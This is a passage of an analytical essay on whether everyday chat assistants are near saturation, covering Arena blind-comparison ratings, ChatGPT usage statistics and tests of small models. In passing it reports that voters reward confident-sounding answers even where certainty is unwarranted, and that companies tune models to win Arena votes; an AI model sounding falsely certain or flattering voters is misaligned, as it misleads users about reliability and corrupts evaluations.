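*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, tested how often such overshooting happens. The researchers surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each of 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used as examples, and did not mention the theory until the end of each conversation. In 60 cases, the experts thought the established companies had not exceeded their customers' needs and were unlikely to. Only seven cases matched all four main elements of the theory. The researchers had expected overshooting to be common in computing, but the experts found it infrequent there too.

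This is a serious problem for anyone who treats overshooting as a law, especially because Christensen and Raynor chose the examples. It is less of a problem for the claim about chat, because the experts judged whole markets in hindsight, and a company can meet the needs of its average customer while giving its least demanding ones far more than they can use. Experts also saw overshooting in the other 17 cases. Still, given this result, nobody can infer saturation in chat from how technology companies generally behave.

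### People may start asking for harder things

The best argument against expecting chat assistants to overshoot people's needs is the experts' examples of why overshooting didn't happen in other fields. As office networks became faster, customers found ways to use the extra capacity. Apple put a powerful processor in the original Macintosh to run a graphical interface that made the computer easier to use. One expert, asked about surgery, wondered what exceeding people's needs would look like: "too little risk of death?" MIT Sloan Management Review notes that what people think they need often changes when products improve.

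Something similar happened to Cegłowski's argument. In the 2014 talk on Idle Words, he applied the story of the airliners to computing, arguing that most people no longer needed very high performance and that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014. Within a decade, companies were using enormous amounts of computing to build chat assistants, which more than a billion people now use. People had come to want something that needed far more computing, though he may have been right that the devices of 2014 were good enough for that year's photographs, calls and web pages.

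Suppose, using the illustrative numbers, that the model improves from c = 3 to c = 6 and a person starts asking for harder things, so that only 50% of their requests are now easy, 30% are middling and 20% are hard. The share of requests that the model handles rises from 84% to 88%. It would have reached 97% if the person had kept making the old requests. They still see roughly one failure in eight requests and may say that little has changed. Yet the average value they get from each request has risen from about 1.3 to 6.9, because they now get help with problems they used to deal with alone.

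This reply works only if people's requests change fast enough. In Christensen's data, demand grew as computer owners learned to do more with their machines, but capacity grew about twice as fast. More generally, companies innovate faster than people's lives can change, according to the guide's extract on overshot customers. People may also face only a limited number of hard problems in ordinary life. Most dispute a deposit once every several years and file a tax return once a year. Their harder requests would have to come mainly from handing over tasks they now do themselves, such as planning a move or dealing with an insurer from start to finish.

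People may also stop asking for help with tasks that older models did badly. Someone who got a bad answer about a contract in 2024 may never have asked for that kind of help again. If they gave up on all their hard requests this way, nearly all the requests they still made would succeed. A log of successful everyday requests therefore reflects partly what people need and partly what they learned to expect from older models.

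### Mistakes that people can't see

The formula measures real success, but users can only report the success they perceive. Suppose one model gives 10 wrong answers in every 100, its successor gives 3, and the user notices one wrong answer in five. The user then sees 2 mistakes per 100 answers with the old model and 0.6 with the new one, a drop of 1.4, although the actual drop is 7.

In *Are better models better?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans describes asking ChatGPT in early 2025 how many elevator operators worked in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT gave a wrong number, and kept giving wrong ones after he pointed it to the census, supplied the document and explained where to look. Today's models, several generations later, would probably do much better on this question. Evans's deeper complaint was that he could not have recognised a right answer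 without looking it up himself, so a more accurate model was of no use to him while he still had to check every answer.

He contrasts this with a draft email or ideas for dinner, where a person can see what is wrong and fix it. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whom Willison quotes on his website, says AI is helpful despite its errors if checking the output takes less time than doing the work. Finding a product that fits a list of specifications easily meets that condition. Narayanan adds that errors also matter little when someone wants ideas or criticism to react to.

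These observations support the idea that usefulness levels off for writing and ideas, which are a large part of everyday use, because people can already correct what is wrong. But for answers that are as hard to check as to produce, usefulness may stay near zero through several generations of improvement, which people could easily mistake for a plateau, and then rise sharply once the model is reliable enough for them to stop checking.

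A wrong answer can also be worse than no answer, which the formula above leaves out. Suppose that a right answer about a medicine is worth 1 to someone who will act on it, and a wrong one is worth −20. If the model is right 95% of the time, the average result is 0.95 − (0.05 × 20), or −0.05, so the person would be slightly better off not asking. At 99%, the average is 0.99 − (0.01 × 20), or 0.79. A user might never notice this gain of four percentage points, but it makes the service useful instead of harmful.

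How far this undermines the saturation claim depends on what people do with the answers. A wrong date for a battle does almost no harm if someone mentions it in conversation and forgets it, even if nobody ever notices the error. The argument is much stronger for health, money and the law, where people act on what they read and can't easily judge it. But it does not establish how much better newer models are at those questions, which only people with the relevant knowledge can judge.

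### Small gains in reliability over many steps

Reliability matters most when a task has many steps and a single mistake can ruin it. If the steps are independent and equally reliable, the chance of completing the task is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 98% of the time. Improving from 95% to 99% per step therefore raises the success rate by 46 percentage points for someone relying on the agent for the whole task, but by only four for someone asking for a single answer.

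The calculation is simplified, since real steps are not independent and agents can sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes. If an agent that errs on 5% of steps fixes half of its errors, it gets 97.5% of steps right and completes the 20-step task about 60% of the time. This helps explain why a model can become much better at long tasks when its accuracy on each step improves only a little.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought language models were unlikely to have disappointing economic value, but said that if they did and he had to pick one reason, it would be reliability. He was answering a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview quoted in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*.

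Compounding is a strong argument that agents are far from saturated, but it is a weaker argument about chat, where most requests need one good reply. Errors do compound in long replies. If an answer contains 20 factual claims and each is right 99% of the time, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong. But a reader can often still use most of that reply, whereas an agent that enters the wrong date on a booking may have failed entirely. People who accept Altman's view of chat can therefore accept this arithmetic. They disagree with their critics about whether ordinary people will come to give agents long tasks, as only a small minority of ChatGPT's users do now.

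### What each side should expect to see

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that forecasts with clear yes-or-no answers tend to ask very narrow questions. To test broad disagreements like this one, he suggests it may be better to list the many signs each view predicts, gather data, and judge which view fits the data better. The table applies this method to everyday chat.

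| Kind of evidence | If everyday chat is close to saturated | If stronger models still have much to add |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparisons | On ordinary requests, neither users nor experts consistently prefer the stronger model's answers | Experts find fewer serious errors in the stronger model's answers, even where users can't tell them apart |
| Records of requests | People's requests stay much the same as models improve, and small models handle nearly all of them | Requests become harder after models improve, and small models fall behind on the ones that matter most |
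| Use of advanced features | People who try reasoning models or agents go back to quick chat | People who learn to use them keep doing so and hand over longer tasks |
| Surveys and complaints | Most people are satisfied, and their remaining complaints concern price, tone or convenience | Complaints about mistakes persist, or move to harder tasks |
| Spending | People settle on free or cheap versions and stay there | People pay for stronger models once they have used them for something difficult |
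| Experiments | People do about as well with a weaker model as with a stronger one | People with the stronger model get better results, especially where mistakes are costly |

If people can't tell two answers apart, the answers may be equally good, or people may lack the knowledge to see the differences. Comparing users' judgements with experts' can help show which explanation is right, but asking more users cannot. Low spending is also ambiguous, because people may be satisfied with the free tier, have a tight budget or never have seen the stronger model at work.

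Experiments come closest to measuring usefulness because they compare what people achieve instead of what they notice. But an experiment that gives everyone the same tasks can't detect the harder requests that a better model might lead people to make. To detect those, researchers would need to give people different models for months and let them choose what to ask.

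## Whether people can tell models apart in blind comparisons

In a blind comparison, people judge answers without knowing which model wrote them, so a company's reputation or excitement about a launch can't sway them. The best-known one runs on Arena, the voting site whose scores Stanford HAI cited. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its text ratings.

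### How a vote becomes a rating

When a visitor types a request, Arena picks two models at random and shows their answers side by side, labelled A and B. The visitor can ask follow-up questions, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". Arena names the models only after the vote. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, around 70% of votes between April and July 2025 were the first in their session, so most judgements rest on a short exchange.

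Arena then looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes together. The ratings predict how often model A will beat model B:

expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap is A's rating minus B's. If A is rated 1,520 and B 1,500, the exponent is −20/400, or −0.05. Ten to that power is about 0.89, so A's expected win rate is 1/1.89, or about 53%. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. This is the same curve that related a model's capability to the difficulty of a request, with a rival model's rating in place of the difficulty.

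Predictions of how often people will prefer one model to another depend only on the gap between their ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change none of them. A high rating means that people prefer a model to its rivals, but it doesn't measure how good the answers are. Two models that each win half of their matchups against each other could both be excellent or both be poor.

### What a small gap means for one person

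Arena can detect a 53% preference because it pools so many votes. One person would struggle to. Suppose someone wants no more than a 5% risk of declaring a winner when the models are equal, and an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. The number of comparisons they need is

n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

where p is the better model's win rate, 0.98 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a win rate of 53%, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.03, so n is roughly 2,200. At ten requests a week, that would take more than four years, and both models would be obsolete long before the end. At 64% the person would need about 100 comparisons, and at 76% about 27.

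In July 2026 Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the AI cloud company Hyperbolic, said he probably couldn't tell three leading models apart in 95% of his daily uses. This is one expert's impression, but it is consistent with a small gap in ratings. If two models are indistinguishable on 95% of requests and one always wins on the other 5%, it wins 52.5% of the time overall, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 17 points. A slight advantage on every request would produce the same gap. A user has good reason to want the better model if the 5% includes something like a dispute over a deposit, but not if every answer is only very slightly nicer.

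### The gaps in late 2026

The table compares Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which led on 22 November 2026 with 1,527 points, to some of its rivals. For a model from a year earlier, it uses Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1,451, the top score in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* in October 2025. The last column shows the result of the sample-size formula.

| Gemini 4 Carbon against | Gap in points | Expected win rate | Comparisons one person would need |
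|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, in second place | 7 | 51% | 19,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in March 2026 | 24 | 53% | 1,600 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, in fifteenth place | 34 | 55% | 820 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at about a tenth of the price | 46 | 57% | 450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader in October 2025 | 76 | 61% | 170 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at about a hundredth of the price | 91 | 63% | 120 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, a small model | 222 | 78% | 22 |

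The gap between the top models' scores is smaller than the margin of error. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* (2026), which copies Arena's scores, gives a 95% interval of 1,518 to 1,537 for Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, when the model had only 4,403 votes.

Voters as a group can see a year's progress, but the 2025 leader would still win about two in five comparisons against the 2026 leader. A person who switched from one to the other might therefore need months of side-by-side testing to be sure of the improvement. The 76-point gap between the two models is approximate, because their scores come from tables published a year apart and Arena changed its rules in between.

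Both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 4 Carbon appear in the November table, so comparing them avoids this problem. In the eight months after Opus 4.6 led the site, the best score rose by only 24 points. Anthropic's later models, Opus 5.5 (1,507 points) and Fable 5.2 (1,502), score about the same as Opus 4.6 (1,503). Yet METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up during this period. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath, isn't among Arena's top fifteen for everyday chat.

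This is the best evidence on the site that progress in chat has slowed while progress in capability has not, but it can't show why. Saturation would produce this pattern, and so would companies putting most of their effort into code and mathematics, as Karpathy described.

### Ties

If models were becoming indistinguishable, people should declare more ties. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (2025), the University of Toronto economist El Hadi Caoui counted ties in data that Arena released. Voters in English-language comparisons picked a winner 68% of the time, called a tie 17% of the time and rated both answers bad 15% of the time.

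In blind comparisons, ties became slightly rarer, falling from 18.7% in the summer of 2024 to 16.0% in the spring and summer of 2025. The share of comparisons in which people judged both answers bad fell much further, from 18.8% to 11.4%, although the requests had also changed, with fewer about mathematics.

Win rates usually count a tie as half a win for each side. At the 2025 tie rates, a 53% win rate therefore means that a person would prefer the better model in about 39 comparisons out of 100, the weaker one in about 33, and neither in the rest. Leaving out the ties would reduce the number of comparisons needed to test for a 53% preference to around 1,600, which is still far too many for one person.

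A tie rate for 2026 would be harder to interpret. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons since March, and has counted those votes since May. People in these chats can pick an answer or skip, and Arena ignores the skips, so these votes include no ties. Arena also found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and it now corrects for this. Such a bias matters most when people have little other basis for choosing.

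### Ordinary and expert prompts

Arena publishes a separate ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared it with the general ranking, using data from 1 December 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,460 points and xAI's Grok 4.1 had 1,465, so voters could barely separate them. On expert prompts, Opus had 1,545 and Grok had 1,440. With a 105-point lead, Opus would win about 65% of the time. An expert could detect this difference in under a hundred comparisons, whereas a general user would need tens of thousands to detect the five-point gap.

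Across the 139 models in the analysis, reasoning models typically scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while other models typically scored 9 points lower. However, Opus 4.5 gained more on expert prompts without extended reasoning than with it.

LMArena's expert prompts are harder than its general ones, and the people judging the answers know more, so the comparison can't show which difference widened the gap. Finding out would require experts to judge answers to ordinary people's questions.

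Technical prompts alone don't widen the gaps between models. In Arena's ranking for software and IT prompts, also from 22 November, 22 points separate first and fifteenth place, compared with 34 in the ranking for all prompts. The cheap MiMo-V2.6-Pro is thirteenth in the software and IT ranking, 20 points behind the leader. One reason may be that a single chat reply to a programming question requires little of what makes the newest models better programmers, such as the ability to work through a large codebase for hours.

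Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, found a similar pattern on a rival site. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally interrupts conversations to offer a second, anonymous answer. This is closer to normal use than Arena, where people often arrive to compare models. Versions of Claude with extended reasoning did better on difficult prompts than versions without it, but most prompts needed no more than a school or undergraduate education, and the difficult ones were too rare to raise the reasoning versions' overall ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1,094 without extended reasoning and 1,067 with it.

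People's jobs also affect how often they ask difficult questions. Gu, Jeong and colleagues' *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* draws on more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 comparisons from Scale AI's site. Legal and medical professionals asked difficult questions in their own fields far more often than other people did. Which models people preferred also varied with their profession.

### GPT-4o against GPT-5

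In August 2025, after users objected to OpenAI replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, an anonymous developer built a website to test which model people preferred. It showed visitors pairs of short, unformatted answers from the two models, then told them which model they had chosen more often. VentureBeat reported that slightly more of the people who posted their results had favoured GPT-5, but that many had favoured GPT-4o. These people were not a representative sample, and removing the formatting also removed some of the cues that distinguish the models.

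Arena's ratings are based on far more votes and place the older model higher. In November 2026 it ranked the March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o 101st, GPT-5 with high reasoning 113th, and GPT-5 Chat, the version meant for conversation, 126th. The original GPT-4o of May 2024 came 236th, so OpenAI's updates had raised the model a long way before people grew attached to it. The differences in rank may amount to only a few points. On expert prompts, though, LMArena found that the same version of GPT-4o fell by 18 points while the GPT-5 reasoning models rose by at least 14.

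Other people, judging blind, also liked GPT-4o's answers at least as much as those of its more capable successor, so its loyalists weren't just imagining a difference or reacting only to the loss of something familiar. Whether these preferences reflect usefulness depends partly on what voters reward.

### What wins votes

Caoui mainly aimed to measure this. He used 241,768 comparisons from June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. For each answer, he recorded the model's benchmark scores and the answer's length, formatting, readability and tone. He then estimated how much each characteristic affected people's votes, allowing the effects to vary by type of request. Arena assigns models at random, so his results don't depend on which people choose to use which assistant.

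Voters generally preferred answers from models with higher benchmark scores, but this depended on the benchmark. Higher scores on knowledge tests were associated with more votes on every kind of request. Higher coding scores were associated with more votes on mathematics and programming, but fewer on writing, casual conversation and requests for information. This fits Altman's admission that OpenAI had let GPT-5.2's writing slip while it concentrated on technical skills.

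People disagreed with one another mostly about style. Voters liked complex language in answers to technical questions but usually not in practical advice. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or guidance. Voters also preferred a positive tone and strongly disliked tentative answers. This means a model can win votes by sounding certain when it shouldn't, for instance when someone describes a symptom that could have several causes.

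Caoui then estimated how much consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, rose between the models of July 2024 and those of July 2025. After adjusting the mix of requests to match what people ask ChatGPT, he found an increase of 38% if people choose the best model for each request and 54% if they stick to one company. Gains in intelligence, which he measured by benchmark scores, reasoning and how much text a model can take in, accounted for 61% of the increase for the average user and 71% in coding. In practical guidance, however, 44% to 47% of the gain came from qualities such as tone, readability and formatting.

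These results count against the idea that everyday chat had saturated by mid-2025, since intelligence still produced more than half of the gain. Caoui thinks they are probably upper bounds, because Arena's voters include many researchers and engineers who notice small differences. The study is a preliminary draft, and its data stop just before GPT-5, so it doesn't cover the eight months in 2026 when the top scores rose little. His estimate that the gain is worth $37 to $53 per user per month depends on an earlier survey, which estimated that these models were worth $98 a month to the average American user.

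Length can strongly affect how people vote. In Scale AI's data, an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Caoui, by contrast, found that people liked reasoning models less than other models with equal benchmark scores, and he attributed this to their slowness. His conclusion about speed is less secure than Scale AI's because his data didn't include loading times, which Scale AI measured.

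Both sites try to remove the effects of style from their ratings. They add terms for differences such as length and formatting to the prediction formula, so that a model gets no credit for winning merely by writing more. When Scale AI did this, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth. LMArena has also studied the effect of emotional tone after noticing that recent models had become more expressive.

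The adjusted ratings better reflect the substance of answers, but people using an assistant at home also experience its style. The expected win rates in the table assume equal style, so someone choosing between the actual products might have a much stronger preference, or the opposite one.

### Who votes, and what they can't see

Arena's voters are self-selected, and their requests are unusually technical. Caoui classified 21% of the requests as coding or mathematics, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Scale AI's users were less specialised, and about 60% of them had made three comparisons or fewer, but 89% had a college degree and their median age was 31. Neither site's users can represent groups such as retired people asking about their pensions.

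Arena's short exchanges also leave out much of what people get from an assistant over time, such as its memory of their preferences. Blind voting probably understates progress in accuracy, because voters rarely have a reason to check an answer.

### The criticism of Arena

Companies advertise their Arena scores. Willison (2025) noted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were using these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. This gives companies a strong reason to pursue high scores for their own sake.

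*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper by researchers at Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Arena let them privately test many versions of a model before release and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The same companies also received much more of Arena's data, which they could use to train models that its voters would prefer.

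Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score about 5 points up or down (a standard error of 5). On average, the highest score will be about 10 points too high. That is more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026, but far less than the 76 points between the leaders of 2025 and 2026. The error also shrinks as the chosen version collects new votes.

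Arena disputed the paper's account, saying that every company was welcome to submit more models for testing and that those submitting fewer were not being treated unfairly. It also said that it published scores only for models that companies had released. Pre-release testing is a large part of its work. It once reported more than 300 such tests, alongside about 400 public models.

More votes reduce the effect of luck on a model's ranking, but not the effect of tailoring the model to voters' tastes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised for Arena, which was different from the version it released. Arena tightened its policy and said that Meta should have made this clearer, as Willison recorded. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in a passage Willison quoted, that the released model had "no tuning for that at all"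 and so ranked lower.

If other companies also tune their models to Arena's voters, even within the rules, some of the rise in ratings since 2025 reflects answers becoming more agreeable rather than more useful. Ratings would then overstate progress in everyday chat. Voters also fail to notice errors, which would make the ratings understate it. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

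## What people ask for, and how much of it smaller models can do

OpenAI's records of ChatGPT use are a better guide than Arena to what people want from an assistant in everyday life, because Arena's visitors are not typical users. Researchers have also tested how often small models can answer everyday questions as well as large ones.

### A million ChatGPT conversations

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, analysed one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. It covered only the consumer plans and excluded under-18s, people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, deleted conversations and logged-out users.

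Nobody on the team read the messages. Software first removed personal details, and then GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, classified each message. It followed separate written instructions for judging whether the message seemed to be part of someone's job and for assigning it to one of 24 topics. The model also received up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear by itself.

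Three broad topics made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. Practical guidance (tailored advice, such as tutoring or a workout plan) stayed at about 29%. Seeking information rose from 14% to 24% between July 2024 and July 2025, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. About two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or summarise text the user supplied. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%.

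People ask Claude for different things than they ask ChatGPT. Anthropic found that 33% of work-related conversations with Claude were about coding. Chatterji and colleagues think the difference comes partly from who uses Claude. Anthropic also counted only requests that might relate to an occupation. A levelling-off in everyday use would therefore affect ChatGPT more than Claude.

The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, to 1.9 billion a day. Most of the shift came from existing users changing their habits rather than from new users.

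The researchers also sorted messages into "asking" for information or advice, "doing", where the person wants ChatGPT to produce something such as an email or a table, and "expressing", which is neither. Over the whole period, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Asking and doing were level in July 2024, but by late June 2025 asking had risen to 51.6% and doing had fallen to 34.6%. Use therefore shifted towards asking, and people find mistakes harder to spot in answers than in drafts.

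In every group by sign-up date, people also sent more messages the longer they had been users. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this both to better models and to people slowly finding new uses for abilities the models already had. Only the growth caused by better models would be evidence against saturation, and message counts can't separate it from the rest.

### How the mix has changed

OpenAI now publishes these statistics regularly as Signals. For the October 2026 release, it classified a million messages a month using the same instructions as in the 2025 study. Rijo (2026) went through all 24 spreadsheets in that release for *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

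| Share of consumer requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Anything related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that seeking information now makes up about one message in five, roughly the same share as writing. The September figures put non-work use at 67.8%. This is not a fall from the 73% given for June 2025, because OpenAI recalculated the earlier months when it enlarged its sample. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) shows that the new series starts lower, with non-work use at 48.4% in July 2024.

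Technical requests have fallen in these figures, which leave out OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that technical work is probably moving to coding agents, so the fall does not mean that people need less technical help. If the hardest requests leave chat, the remaining ones will look easier even if people's needs have not changed. The mix of users has changed too. Adults aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of requests in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%.

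There is also some evidence that individuals broaden their use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of accounts created after mid-October 2025. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker than it sounds because it includes every kind of task a person had ever tried, so it can only go up. Someone who asked for a poem once and never again still counts as having broadened their use.

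The evidence is mixed on whether people increasingly hand over whole tasks. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) mainly compares settings, although its title suggests a change over time. It found that people are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something at work as elsewhere. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its title with an OpenAI study, did find a change over time. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their full chat histories, 202,590 conversations in all. The share of conversations that delegated a task rose from under 20% in early 2023 to between 30% and 35% in late 2025. The participants came from a crowdsourcing site, so they may be more used to handing work to a computer than most people. The researchers also classified whole conversations, whereas OpenAI classified single messages,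 so a long conversation about one task counts once in their data but could supply many messages to OpenAI's.

These topic labels don't measure difficulty. Questions about boiling eggs and contesting a will could both count as how-to advice. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* gives a better idea of how often the stakes are high. It analysed 3.4 million conversations that 65,689 American adults shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common main subject, at 10.2% of conversations. Another 7.8% involved politics, government or law, and in just over half of those, people asked about their own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. That is about 4% of all conversations, close to programming's share of messages in OpenAI's study. The panel is American and opted in, so the shares may differ elsewhere, but they suggest that consequential questions are a regular part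 of everyday use.

### Judging satisfaction from the next message

Chatterji and colleagues also tried to measure whether people were happy with the answers. They had GPT-5 look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message, if there was one, and label the exchange good, bad or unknown. Presumably "perfect, thanks" would lead to a good label, and a complaint that the answer ignored the question would lead to a bad one.

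Between late 2024 and July 2025, the share of bad exchanges, excluding those of unknown quality, fell from about 25% to under 20%. That decline is hard to explain if chat was already saturated in 2024.

Part of the improvement may come from a change in the mix of requests. Asking messages received good labels much more often than doing messages, and asking became more common over the period. The satisfaction ratio could therefore have risen somewhat even if ChatGPT had handled each kind of request as well as before.

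The ratio of good to bad exchanges varied widely by topic. It was more than seven for self-expression, which includes chitchat and personal reflection, 2.7 for technical help, and 1.7 for images and other media. ChatGPT may have been worse at code and pictures, or its mistakes there may have been easier to notice. People can see when a program crashes or a picture shows a hand with six fingers, but wrong advice about a pension looks much like right advice. A high ratio for advice could therefore mean that the advice was good or that people missed the errors.

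Many exchanges also end without any reaction. Rutgers University found that only 19% of political conversations contained a reaction to one of ChatGPT's answers. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of these conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. When they disputed an answer, they mostly asserted a view they already held 80% of the time. Politics is a special case, but on any topic, a signal based on the user's next message misses people who get a useless answer and turn to a search engine, as well as people who act on a wrong answer.

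The satisfaction labels are unreliable. OpenAI published most of its classification instructions but not the ones for satisfaction. *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's blog post about the study's methods, points out that the team checked its classifiers against people's judgements of only 149 conversations. The human judges' agreement with one another on satisfaction was 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people reading the same conversation can't agree on whether the user was satisfied, a model's labels are rough at best. A steady bias would distort the level of satisfaction more than the trend, but nobody has shown that the bias was steady while users and topics were changing.

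### Small models on real requests

Usage records can't show whether a weaker model would have done as well. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, from Stanford and the company Together AI, tested this directly in *Intelligence per Watt* (2025, revised 2026). They gave more than a million questions to over 20 local models, which can run on a person's own computer. They counted a model as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters, the internal numbers it uses to produce each word fragment.

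Some of these models are larger than the limit suggests. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of them, has about 120 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them at a time. When compressed, it fits in the 128 gigabytes of memory available on a high-end Apple computer, far more memory than most people's computers have.

The questions included 500,000 real prompts from WildChat, which people had sent to ChatGPT through a free research site, and 500,000 reasoning problems, many of them in science and mathematics. The rest were multiple-choice questions from two academic tests, MMLU Pro for general knowledge and SuperGPQA for graduate-level subjects. Answers to the reasoning problems and tests were right if they matched the known solution. Chat requests have no known solution, so GPT-4o compared each local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. The local model's reply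 passed if GPT-4o judged it at least as good.

The table shows how many questions the best single local model got right, how many at least one local model got right, and how many at least one of three large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5) got right.

| Questions | Best single local model | Best local model for each question | Best large model for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
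| Chat requests (WildChat) | 88.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Reasoning problems | 64.9% | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| MMLU Pro | 80.4% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 51.5% | 77.0% | 66.5% |

The paper's finding that local models can handle 88.7% of requests refers to the best local model for each question. This overstates what the small models can do, because the researchers chose the best model after seeing the answers. MMLU Pro questions have up to ten options, and on a question with ten, at least one of 20 programs guessing at random would be right about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real models don't guess at random, but pooling more of them still raises the combined score. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that this explains how the pooled local models beat the three large ones. An appendix table also gives the share of reasoning problems that at least one local model solved as 63%, well below the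 88.3% in the main results.

For a person with one assistant, the best single model is the fairer guide. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the best local model could handle 23.2% of the whole mix of requests in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. The rate of improvement is uncertain, though. They also report relative gains over the same two years of only 32% on chat requests and 50% on reasoning problems. These are the two main parts of the mix, so the overall figure couldn't have tripled if the researchers had measured all the gains in the same way. By either measure, small models improved substantially, and those of 2026 probably do better still.

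GPT-4o rated the best local model of October 2025 as good as or better than the larger model on 88.9% of chat requests, and worse on the remaining one in nine or so. In mid-2025, 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At that rate, an average user of the local model would get nearly three replies a week that were worse than the larger model's.

The 88.9% figure may understate adequacy, because a worse reply can still be good enough. But a draw can also mean that both replies contain the same mistake, or that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, missed a mistake in one of them. The comparison model, Qwen3-235B, led the open-weight models on LMArena in August 2025 but was not a frontier model then, let alone by late 2026. The result shows that a model on an expensive home computer can nearly match a good large model at chat, but not that either gives good advice.

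Small models do worse when people vote. Arena's ratings for November 2026 implied that Granite 4.1 8B would lose about 78% of its comparisons with the leading model. The two results don't contradict each other, because Granite is much smaller than GPT-OSS-120B and its rival was a year newer than Qwen3-235B. Whether small models can handle chat depends heavily on which small model is tested, which rival it faces and who judges.

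### Sending easy requests to cheap models

If most requests are easy, a company can save money by sending only the difficult ones to its strongest model. A router is a program that makes this choice. RouteLLM, one of the systems that Saad-Falcon and colleagues review, was trained on people's preferences between answers to choose between a strong and a weak model before either replies. It cut costs by up to 85% while keeping quality at GPT-4's level, but its developers tested it mainly on academic benchmarks. FrugalGPT uses a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a stronger one takes over if the system rates that answer as unreliable. A cascade can base its choice on an actual reply, but the company pays for two answers whenever the cheap model fails.

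Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million requests. A router that always chose the right model would send 80.7% of them to one of four small models and the rest to Qwen3-235B, cutting costs by 73.8% compared with sending everything to the large model. A router that was right 80% of the time still cut costs by 59%. Researchers' best routers are right on 70% to 85% of real requests.

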